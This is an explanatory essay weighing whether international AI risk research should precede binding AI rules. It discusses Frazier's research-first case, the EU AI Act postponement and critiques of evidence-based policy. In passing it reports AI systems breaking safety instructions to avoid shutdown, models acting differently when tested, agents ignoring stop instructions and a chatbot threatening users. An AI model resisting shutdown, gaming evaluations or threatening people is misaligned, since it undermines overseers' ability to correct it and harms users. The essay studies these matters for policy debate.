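# Should International Institutions Fund AI Risk Research Before Binding AI Rules Are Written?

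## What the question asks

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards and promises with which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. One open dispute is whether research into AI's risks should come before binding rules. Some scholars want countries to pool money and experts to study the dangers of the most advanced systems first, and to write binding rules once that research can guide them. Others want rules immediately, or rules and research together, and some want no international arrangement for either.

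In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 experts, which published its first findings in July. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early rely on weak evidence, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. The European Union (EU) binds developers through its AI Act of 2024, and some countries have passed their own laws, which the panel found fragmented and in places contradictory. As of late 2026, no global treaty sets binding limits on the most capable systems.

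### What the existing treaty covers

One AI treaty does exist, so that last point needs checking. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific limits to later agreements, called protocols. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights. They must also adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate", and consider whether some uses should be banned.

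The treaty's gaps mostly concern frontier AI. Its duties apply directly to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each country decides how to address the risks from all other companies and declares its choice. The treaty excludes national defence and most research and development before release, and countries need not apply it to national security work. It does not limit what a developer may train or set a capability level at which extra duties begin.

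The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cannot be in force yet. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months after that. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, so the convention can take effect in February 2027 at the earliest. The United States has signed it but China has not, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

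Other talks have produced less. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without human control ended with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The same month the US Treasury Secretary said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Both sets of talks concerned military uses, so even a binding result would not have covered civilian frontier AI.

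### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. This group changes quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models scored 36% in 2023 and around 95% by the spring of 2026, so a leading model of 2023 would no longer qualify. One example from the first half of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that Mozilla's engineers used to make the Firefox browser more secure.

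Risk research is new research meant to find, measure or reduce harms from AI, rather than to make AI more capable. It includes the laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which required researchers to design the situation, obtain the models and run them. The two kinds of research can overlap, since a hard test for an AI system measures danger and also shows its developer where the system still fails.

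A scientific assessment, such as the UN Panel's report, is a structured review of existing research that states what is known, how certain it is, and where experts disagree.

Binding rules are enforceable legal duties set by a treaty or by national or EU law, such as the EU's AI Act. Voluntary commitments are pledges, codes and accords that no court or regulator can enforce, so a company that breaks one may harm its reputation but won't be fined. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) describes a set of these commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

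### Funding research and assessing it

The question is about funding risk research, but most existing or proposed international bodies only assess such research. The UN Panel's mandate is "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Its work consisted of a three-day meeting in person, more than 60 online meetings and a great deal of reading, with no experiments. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor, supported this work.

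That arrangement has limits. The United Nations experts could not yet draw confident conclusions about, for example, how much AI really helps non-state groups pursue biological weapons, or how well existing governance instruments work in practice. An assessment can record these gaps, but filling them takes researchers, computing power and access to the models, which can be expensive. Realistic test environments for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) cost more to build than a knowledge quiz, and the experts judged that few organisations had invested enough in them.

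Proposals for new bodies also often call for assessing research rather than conducting it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, recommended a UN process that would involve governments closely and report on a wide range of AI issues every few years, and a separate body that would report annually on the risks of advanced AI. Neither report would require new experiments. Even the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues for putting research before regulation in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations* (2024), leans toward assessment. He compares CERN, the European laboratory that conducts particle physics research, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which writes consensus reports on climate science, and finds the IPCC the more feasible model in current world politics. A government could therefore agree with him that research should come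 first and still have nobody to run the tests.

### Three meanings of "before"

People who want research "before" rules can mean three different things. The differences matter most when the research runs late or settles nothing.

On the strictest reading of the question, governments adopt no binding rule until the research body has reported. A late report would then delay the rule, and an inconclusive one may mean that no rule is adopted.

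On a looser reading, research gets money and attention first, and rules wait for particular findings. Governments decide in advance which finding would justify which measure. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post from August 2026, takes this approach to the automation of AI research, where AI systems take over the work of building better AI. It recommends first specifying thresholds at which that automation is likely to pose severe risks. The government would push developers to move resources away from the most dangerous research only if they crossed a threshold. The post proposes incentives from the American government, but a treaty could attach a legal duty to a threshold in the same way. A report on the same subject by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes that national AI institutes in different countries work together on guidelines and on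 the technical means to verify compliance. A rule tied to a threshold has no effect while the findings remain unclear. The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody must choose the threshold before the research is finished.

The remaining meaning is that research gets a head start, and rules follow on a fixed date whatever the research has found by then. Suppose governments paid for a research programme in 2027 and agreed at the outset that, from 2029, developers must test their models before release. If the research were poor, the testing rule would be crude, but it would still take effect in 2029.

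Giving research a head start over rule-writing until a set date works only if states keep to that date. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. The states that met in Geneva missed it and gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord that none of them has promised to adopt. A date that binds states so loosely offers little more assurance that rules will follow than waiting for a report would.

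The EU wrote binding AI rules for its own market before any international research programme existed, so the question, read strictly, is already settled there. It is still open for a global treaty and for countries that have not yet legislated.

### Four answers and who holds them

Frazier most clearly holds the research-first position, that international risk research should come before binding rules and shape them. "You need to get the order right," he said on a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. He wants robust research first, so that researchers can bring regulators specific proposals to test and refine further. His model is car safety, where crash tests expose the weak points of new designs and standards follow. In his full paper, he also concludes that an international body would do this research better than national or local ones. His wording seems closest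 to the strict meaning of "before" in the question.

People who want rules first think the danger is already clear enough. In November 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published an example of an international agreement to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Research could continue under such a halt, but the halt would not be delayed for it. US Representative Yassamin Ansari also wants rules first, at the national level. She has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and wrote that this "can't wait until 2027".

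Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr support the parallel approach, in which research and a first set of rules start together and governments revise the rules as evidence arrives. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of their commentary, they want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and mandatory testing before release. The same governments would pool money for safety research and share test facilities. Guterres appears closer to their view than to Frazier's, although he is the UN Panel's most prominent sponsor. UN News (2026) quotes him telling governments "do not wait" at the launch of the Panel's report. Supporting scientific assessment therefore does not commit anyone to delaying rules until the science is done.

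McBride and Thierer reject all binding international rules. They argue that countries cannot agree on what "safe" AI means, that companies and states will not give inspectors the access to models and code they would need, and that rivals would cheat while the United States restricted itself. President Trump took a similar position in November 2026, saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". These positions fit "neither" imperfectly, because they concern rules and barely address shared research. McBride and Thierer call dialogue between countries on AI safety wise, but they propose continued American leadership in AI instead of a treaty, and they do not propose a joint research programme.

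| Position | Joint international research | Binding international rules | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research first | Now | Once research can guide them | Frazier |
| Rules first | Useful, but no precondition | Now | MIRI |
| Parallel approach | Now | A first set now, revised later | LaForge and Orr |
| Neither | No programme proposed | No | McBride and Thierer |

Frazier and the treaty sceptics would both oppose a binding AI treaty now, but they differ over what research could change. Frazier expects good findings to lead to regulation. The sceptics' objections concern enforcement and rivalry between states, and better evidence about AI risk would not resolve most of them.

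### A hard case: the duty to report incidents

Suppose a country passes a law whose only requirement is that companies selling AI systems report serious incidents to a regulator. They may still build and release whatever they like. It is not obvious whether such a law is a rule or a research tool.

The United Nations experts treat a duty to report incidents as a form of measurement. Their list of ways to track how AI behaves after release includes an EU law that will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It also includes incident databases maintained by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

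Under the definitions above, the law is a binding rule because a regulator can punish a company that does not report. Binding rules are defined by their legal force and risk research by its purpose, so a single measure can bind companies and also serve research. The reports are only data until someone checks them, compares them and looks for patterns. A law like this is best called an evidence-producing rule, meaning a binding rule that creates information about risk by requiring companies to test, report, disclose or admit auditors.

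Taken literally, "before" would delay the reporting law until the research is finished, even though the reports would be some of the best material the researchers could have. That loss could be serious, because the experts found that government specialists mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures that the law already requires.

Advocates of doing research first can make an exception for rules that produce evidence, and probably should. But they would then be accepting that some binding rules belong at the start, which is most of what advocates of the parallel approach claim. Lawmakers would also have to define a "serious incident" before anyone has shown which incidents matter, and a poor definition could hide early signs of danger among trivial reports. A cap on what companies may train or release is harder to justify this way, because it needs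 much more evidence than it produces. The order of research and rules is most disputed for limits of that kind.

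## The argument for research before rules

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, makes the fullest case for putting research first. He does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules that lawmakers write without evidence tend to aim at the wrong targets or age badly.
2. Markets pay for too little risk research, because it earns no return.
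3. Good risk research makes rules better and easier to justify.
4. So research should come first, and rules should follow from it.

The first premise rests on Frazier's view that regulation is bound to come, because people will sooner or later discover the dangers of any widely used technology. Nothing guarantees that anyone will study those dangers in advance. If nobody does, he argues, lawmakers will react to the most recent accident, and their law may soon be out of date or even change the technology for the worse.

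The third premise covers both the content and the politics of a rule. Research can show regulators which measures would reduce a danger, and it gives politicians a reason to spend money and effort on the subject, including on more research.

A reader could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Someone who believes that evidence improves rules, and that markets won't supply enough of it, might want governments to fund research and pass a modest first law in the same year. Ruling out that option requires a further premise, either that an early rule does more harm than having no rule for a while, or that work on rules takes money and attention away from research. Frazier relies mostly on the second. He says that people worried about AI have concentrated on regulation, and he would rather see resources go into research than into designing the ideal regulator. This supports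 a bigger research budget, but it would also apply in a country that had already passed its AI law.

### The research-regulation cycle

Frazier argues that research and rules should fit together in a research-regulation cycle. Researchers first study the risks of a new technology, and their work has to be verifiable, reliable and timely. They or others then turn the findings into recommendations that policymakers can understand and act on. Regulators write rules that put the recommendations into effect and fund new research into open questions, and the cycle starts again.

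Suppose researchers found that one kind of AI agent often ignores an instruction to stop if its task is unfinished. They might recommend a standard test for this, with a pass mark, and a regulator might require developers to run it before release. The law requiring the test would also fund a study of whether agents that pass it stop when their users tell them to. The results would shape the next version of the test.

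The model depends on broad, exploratory research. Frazier places scientific work on a spectrum from pure research, which aims only to extend knowledge, to applied research, which has to solve a set practical problem. Pure researchers can change direction when they find something unexpected, while applied researchers mostly cannot. He puts risk research near the pure end because a broad search has a better chance of finding dangers nobody anticipated. A regulator who commissions a study of a known problem will probably learn only about that problem.

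He also says that such research will be useful to policymakers only if there are enough experiments, the findings carry over into policy, and the work covers the technology's effects in all parts of the world and over time. This takes money, expertise and independence, which is why he prefers an international body.

In the cycle Frazier describes, rules provide funding for later rounds of research, but somebody else has to pay for the first round, before any rules exist and perhaps before anyone has shown that the danger is real. Recommendations also may not become rules, because a legislature can ignore findings it dislikes and the cycle as described has no deadline to force a decision.

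### What happened with cars

Frazier's main example of a working cycle is American car safety. Insurers, state and local governments and others collect information about accidents. They send it to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body founded by a group of insurers, and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Experts at both use the reports to design crash tests that expose weak points in cars, and they publish the test methods and results. Regulators then update safety standards and crash-reporting requirements, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

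According to an IIHS spokesman whom Frazier consulted, fewer than ten engineers and scientists at the IIHS design and run the tests on new car models, and on average they have worked there for decades. Frazier describes how this research began in Rozenshtein, Frazier and Patja's *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research* (2024), the podcast episode about the paper. Insurers collected details of real crashes, including how fast the cars were going, what kind of cars they were, and where the passengers ended up. They shared the records among themselves and later began to reproduce crashes in a research facility by driving cars into walls.

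All of this came late. Frazier says in the same conversation that cars ran for decades without seat belts or airbags, until the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and insurers drew attention to the harm. He concedes in the paper that the IIHS appeared only after the dangers of cars had become obvious. Ideally, he writes, researchers would have studied those dangers by the time the Model T went on sale. He therefore wants AI to go through the same process much faster.

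That is a fair use of the example, but it does not establish that research should come before rules. In Frazier's own account, some regulation came before good research. Lawmakers worked from accident reports that often left out a crash's cause, its severity and whether it was preventable. The insurers' tests later gave them better material. Evidence that the resulting laws saved lives then persuaded the government to do more research of its own.

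The federal law of 1966 also took the parallel approach. It set up binding national safety standards for cars together with the means to study them. Congress gave a regulator the power to bind manufacturers without first funding a research programme and waiting for its results.

Defenders of research first can reply that some private crash research came before NHTSA, which relied heavily on the IIHS's tests. This is true, and it supports the premise that research makes rules better. But it also suggests that a modest amount of research was enough to begin, and that regulators could improve the standards afterwards. The crash-reporting requirements do not fit a strict order of research before rules either, because they are rules that produce evidence, and the reports inform the next tests.

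Research and regulation are also harder for frontier AI than for cars. Car crashes are frequent and visible, and engineers can repeat them in a laboratory. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI have not happened, so there is no accident record from which to design a test. This makes deliberate research more valuable, because lessons from accidents would come too late, but also less likely to produce a clear answer that a legislature could act on.

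### Why markets might not pay

The second premise is that private investors have little incentive to fund risk research. They fund research that they expect to pay them back, and a study that finds a danger in a product gives its maker nothing new to sell and may delay a release. Frazier therefore expects risk research to depend on public money, as he says it generally does in other fields. In biotechnology, for example, researchers have called for more public funding to study possible harms, and private companies have done little to find out how new techniques might affect poorer countries.

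The sums he cites from 2024 partly support his argument. A working group of US senators recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation, while its proposals for studying risk were vaguer and much smaller. The US National Science Foundation was overseeing $140 million for six AI projects, only some of which counted as risk research. The British government had announced £8.5 million in grants for work on AI safety. These figures show that risk research received a small share of the attention and money, but working out how much it needs would require an estimate of what the missing studies would cost and what governments would learn from them.

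Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Frazier, asked why AI companies could not do this research themselves. He argued that a toaster maker tests whether its toasters explode because it may have to pay if they do, and that some people at AI companies care a great deal about safety. Frazier answered that carmakers saw the crashes and still did not do the research and share it. He expects the profit motive to prevail at AI companies too, though he said he would love to be proven wrong.

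His own example complicates that answer. The insurers who paid for crash research were private companies, and they paid because safer cars meant fewer claims. Markets can evidently fund risk research when somebody loses money from the harm and can lose less by understanding it. The premise would be more accurate if it said that companies underfund research into harms they do not have to pay for.

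Stated that way, the premise supports some binding rules as well as public research. If developers had to compensate people their systems harmed, they and their insurers would have a reason to study those harms. A legal duty to test before release would also make companies pay for research they might otherwise skip. Neither rule would produce the broad, open-ended search Frazier wants, because companies would concentrate on the harms they were liable for or the tests they had to pass. Public money would still be necessary for the rest.

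AI companies already do some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published results from tests for dangers such as models helping people make biological weapons. However, the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major AI companies on their openness, and most did poorly at sharing information about how they reduce risks. A larger public research budget would not by itself make companies share that information.

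By Frazier's own standard, readers should know who funds the series in which his paper appears. He warns that backers can distort a research agenda, and that regulators and the public may doubt a researcher's findings once they learn of ties to industry. The series receives financial support from the Knight Foundation, an American philanthropy, and Meta, which develops advanced AI models and so has a commercial interest in how soon binding rules arrive. The series discloses this funding and states that neither funder chose the topics or authors or had any editorial role. Nothing here shows that the money influenced the argument, and the funding does not make the premises stronger or weaker.

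### Why the EU postponed its own rules

The European Union provides the strongest recent evidence that early rules misfire. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for "high-risk" AI were to follow in stages. These duties include requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them before any applied.

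| High-risk AI systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Parliament and Council adopted the amending law on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. Companies had to prepare for months without being sure which deadline would apply.

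The lawmakers' main explanation is that the standards, guidance and national authorities needed to apply the law were not ready. Companies were meant to rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn a general legal duty into steps a company can follow. The law may require a system to be robust, for instance, while the standard describes how to check that it is. Official guidance could have stood in for the standards, but it was late too. Some countries had also not set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Hanane Taidi, who heads a trade body for the companies that check compliance, told Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. She said the companies that check compliance could not get official status until the authorities were named.

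None of this shows that the EU had misjudged the dangers. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendment, the European Commission said that its changes did not affect which AI systems the Act regulates or what the Act requires of them. The Commission cited no new research showing that high-risk systems were safer than lawmakers had believed.

A lack of knowledge partly explains the missing standards, because nobody can write a good test for robustness without knowing how to measure it. Better research before 2024 might have made the standards easier to write. But a report on AI's risks would not have named national authorities or written the standards, and a law passed after such a report would still have needed both. The delay therefore supports a narrower lesson than Frazier's, that legislators should not set a date for a duty to take effect until they have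 a realistic plan for the standards and authorities it depends on.

The European Commission also openly cited business costs. It presented the proposal as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the burden of regulation, and estimated that it could save about €297 million to €433 million. The Commission received 718 responses in a first round of consultations and 513 in a later one, heard from 106 small and medium-sized firms through a separate panel, and held many private meetings. It said the feedback converged on a need to simplify how some digital rules apply. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

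Those documents cannot show how far lobbying determined the outcome. They make clear that reducing companies' costs was a goal, but not whether the EU would have postponed the duties if the standards had been ready. The standards were late, however, and companies could reasonably complain that they were about to face legal duties without instructions for meeting them.

How the EU delayed its AI duties matters to the debate over whether research or rules should come first. The Commission originally proposed to tie the start dates to the readiness of standards. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for sensitive uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available, and those for regulated products after twelve months. The latest possible dates were December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The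 final law kept only those two dates.

The EU considered making its rules wait for technical work but chose a fixed delay instead. Work on the standards is continuing, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards. If the standards are late again, the duties will still begin in December 2027 unless legislators postpone them again.

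### Better examples of misfiring rules

Some less prominent changes to the same law support Frazier's first premise better than the postponement does. The Act treated certain AI systems as high-risk if they served as a "safety component" of a product. The European Parliament and Council found this definition unclear and thought it might also cover systems that were not high-risk, so they narrowed it to exclude, for example, features meant only for convenience or efficiency. They also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, after finding that strict obligations did not suit every kind of business.

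Another change made the law stricter. The original list of prohibited practices did not expressly ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. After such tools spread widely, the amendment banned them, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers in 2024 had thus gone too far in some places and missed a serious harm in another, as Frazier would predict of rules written early.

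He would also predict that bad rules stay in force too long, but the EU case supports this less well. Legislators corrected these mistakes about two years after the Act entered into force. They learned about some of them by applying the law. The staff-training duty, for instance, was already in effect when companies reported that it did not suit them. Researchers could have anticipated a few of the problems, perhaps including the spread of "nudification" apps, but they would have had more trouble showing how thousands of different businesses would cope with a duty that did not yet exist.

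The EU's experience is also weak evidence about rules for frontier AI. The postponed duties mostly concern uses of AI, such as hiring. The Act's separate obligations for general-purpose AI models already applied when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the new dates do not affect them. Showing that rules for the most capable models do not work as intended would require evidence about those obligations.

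### Evidence-based rules need not wait

People who call for evidence-based AI policy want lawmakers to choose rules based on evidence. This leaves open whether lawmakers should pass a rule this year, though people sometimes treat it as a demand for delay. Lawmakers could take several measures today that would add to the evidence, and some of these measures are binding rules.

Outside researchers who study how easily someone could misuse an AI model often have to get around its safeguards. Many developers' terms of service forbid this, so the researchers risk losing access to the model or facing legal action. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning protection for people who test AI systems in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. American law already gives computer security researchers similar protection. A law could solve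 this problem for AI researchers, but money alone would not, because a well-funded laboratory would face the same terms of service.

Lawmakers could also require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results. Frazier criticises the EU for neglecting research in the AI Act. The Act does mainly impose duties, but these include monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. Postponing the high-risk rules therefore reduces the burden on companies but may delay some of the evidence about whether the rules are needed.

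Evidence can justify measures other than AI rules before scientists agree about AI itself. Researchers still disagree about how much today's models add to the risk of a biological attack, beyond what people could already do with older tools such as a search engine. They call this added danger marginal risk. But suppliers of dangerous biological materials and badly protected computer systems are weak points whether or not an attacker uses AI. Governments can strengthen both now on the evidence they have.

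Frazier's first premise also applies to evidence-producing rules. Legislators have to decide which developers must test and report, and they often go by how much computing power a company used to train a model or how much the training cost. Both are rough proxies for how dangerous a model is. A threshold that captures the most capable models one year may miss a cheaper and equally capable model the next, and regulators would never receive the most important reports. Researchers could suggest a better measure, but it would probably become outdated too. For rules of this kind, a set procedure for revising the threshold would help more than delaying its adoption.

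## The arguments against waiting for research

A procedure for revising rules is useful only once a rule exists, and critics of the research-first position think that waiting for research could delay the rule for too long. They argue that the evidence may come too late, that the people who produce it may slant it, that governments should guard against grave dangers before anyone has proved they are real, and that enough evidence for some rules already exists. Advocates of research first can answer some of these objections much better than others.

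### The evidence may come too late

The timing objection has three premises: AI could do serious harm before researchers have documented the danger, some of that harm would be hard to undo, and a rule based on weak evidence would, on balance, be better than no rule.

The evidence dilemma makes the last of these premises the most doubtful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. They say that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, or even do harm. The United Nations panel describes the same dilemma but puts more weight on the downsides of waiting. The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report and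 co-chairs the UN panel.

Evidence about AI arrives slowly partly because some of it comes only from use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so the tests alone would not have exposed the problem. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently in each. A government that waits for this kind of evidence has to let people use the system first.

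The rapid pace of change makes the delay more harmful. The United Nations panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four to seven months. Official processes are much slower. The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due for a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The table shows how much task length would grow during that wait and two others if the doubling continued.

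| Process | Duration | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's next annual report (July 2026 to May 2027) | 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| First full International AI Safety Report (November 2023 to January 2025) | 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention, from signature to its earliest possible start (September 2024 to February 2027) | 29 months | 18 times | 150 times |

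The convention's 29 months do not include the negotiations that came before. The multiples are also only a rough guide to risk, since a system that can handle tasks 18 times as long is not 18 times as dangerous. Scores on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in real software, come closer to measuring danger. The best systems succeeded on 83.1% of its 1,507 tasks in 2026, up from 22.6% about a year earlier. A report on AI-assisted hacking that took a year to write would have described a much weaker threat than the one its readers faced.

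David Collingridge, a scholar of technology, described the same problem in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that control gets harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it resist change.

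AI may be following this pattern quickly. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. A few models support services in health care, finance and education, and fixing a fault in one after release can disrupt everything that depends on it. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the model.

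Advocates of doing research first can reply that rapid AI progress undermines rules too. Bengio and colleagues point out that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Legal thresholds based on training compute may already miss some capable systems, because developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers a question. Collingridge's point about vested interests also applies to rules, since regulators, compliance firms and companies that have already paid to comply may have reasons to keep an outdated law. Assessments can be fairly quick. The UN panel published its first findings about five months after its appointment.

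Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep several technical options open. He thought that many small units of production allowed more flexibility than a few large, specialised ones, which is nearly the opposite of how frontier AI has developed. By his standard, legislators can act early if the rule is easy to revise, or wait if the technology will stay easy to change. Waiting is harder to defend on those terms than a testing rule that a legislature can repeal, because no government can recall a model published in the meantime.

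The research-first reply is therefore a sound objection to rigid early rules, but it does not justify finishing the research before starting work on rules. If governments spend 14 months on an assessment and only then begin to negotiate a treaty, the two delays add up. Doing both at the same time would save most of the time taken by the shorter one.

### The evidence may be skewed

Even a fast research programme might study the wrong risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments which demand strong evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks. Researchers study what they can measure, get data on and find funding for. The companies that the rules would bind hold much of the data and fund much of the research. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to overlook harms that those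 companies have not studied or disclosed.

Their example of withheld data is Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so outside researchers learned little. Companies may also avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in court. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence of danger in its files, even if the danger is real.

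Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the information that companies withhold. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel. Bengio and colleagues say that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. Building a comparable system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost no one can replicate one independently.

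Some of the bias in the evidence arises without bad faith. Developers can easily spot openly prejudiced statements in a language model's answers and train the model to stop making them, but subtler associations persist and are harder to detect. A review of AI safety tests found that many mostly measured how capable the systems were. Unprecedented harms are even easier to miss. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

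Their evidence that industry money distorts research is weaker. They cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to performance appeared far more often than user rights and ethical principles. They also cite a study in which most of the computer science academics examined had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. These findings show what researchers tend to care about and that companies have the opportunity to influence them, but not that company money changed any particular result.

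Someone who wants research to come first can accept nearly all of this and conclude that the world needs better research. Frazier wants public funding and an international body partly because he distrusts research with close ties to industry. A legislature that acts today also has to work from the same skewed evidence, and it may well regulate the harms that are easiest to measure. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to use present knowledge to limit what companies may build.

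The case for waiting is weaker against rules that open up company records. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document risks. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which would improve that understanding. They call the burden of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks of AI. This is plausible for their example, a duty to register large models with the government. It is less obvious for all 15 of their proposed measures together, although the biggest developers have already promised to carry out some of them.

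### Telling sincere calls for research from delay

Companies can also use a demand for evidence to put off regulation. Casper and colleagues rely here on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway of disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. On this account, industry interests in each dispute promoted biased science to cast doubt on a danger and told the media that there was not enough evidence to act. This tactic, often called manufactured doubt, works because no amount of research removes all uncertainty. A company only has to keep the question open, not prove that its product is safe, and every new study gives it something else to dispute.

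Calls to wait for more evidence can sound reasonable, and people have used them to oppose action on tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run the company's campaign of delay before he broke with it. He later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

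Casper and colleagues print the remarks from 1965 and 1990 beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess who wrote each. The resemblance proves little, since honest sceptics and paid ones use the same words. Moreover, by 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about catastrophic harm from AI.

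A more specific criticism is that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the article asks for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. It also calls for incident reporting and a registry, though it does not say what part regulators should play in either. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, and Casper both belong to the group that wrote Bengio's 2026 report, so the two camps are closer than the dispute suggests.

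People's plans for the waiting period are a better guide to their sincerity than the words they use. Someone who sincerely wants research first should be able to say which finding would persuade them to accept a rule, and should not raise the standard once that finding arrives. They should also want the research to have a budget and an end date. Their attitude to sharing data is probably the best evidence of their sincerity. A company that opposes a rule for lack of evidence, and also opposes the disclosure that could supply it, has made sure that the wait will not end. Funding a few academic grants is weaker evidence of such a company's motives than opening its records, because it gives up much less by doing so.

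Frazier meets these standards fairly well. He wants a large and independent research programme, and the series that published his paper discloses its funders. But the cycle he describes has no deadline, so a company that wanted only delay could endorse it without giving anything up.

### Precaution before proof

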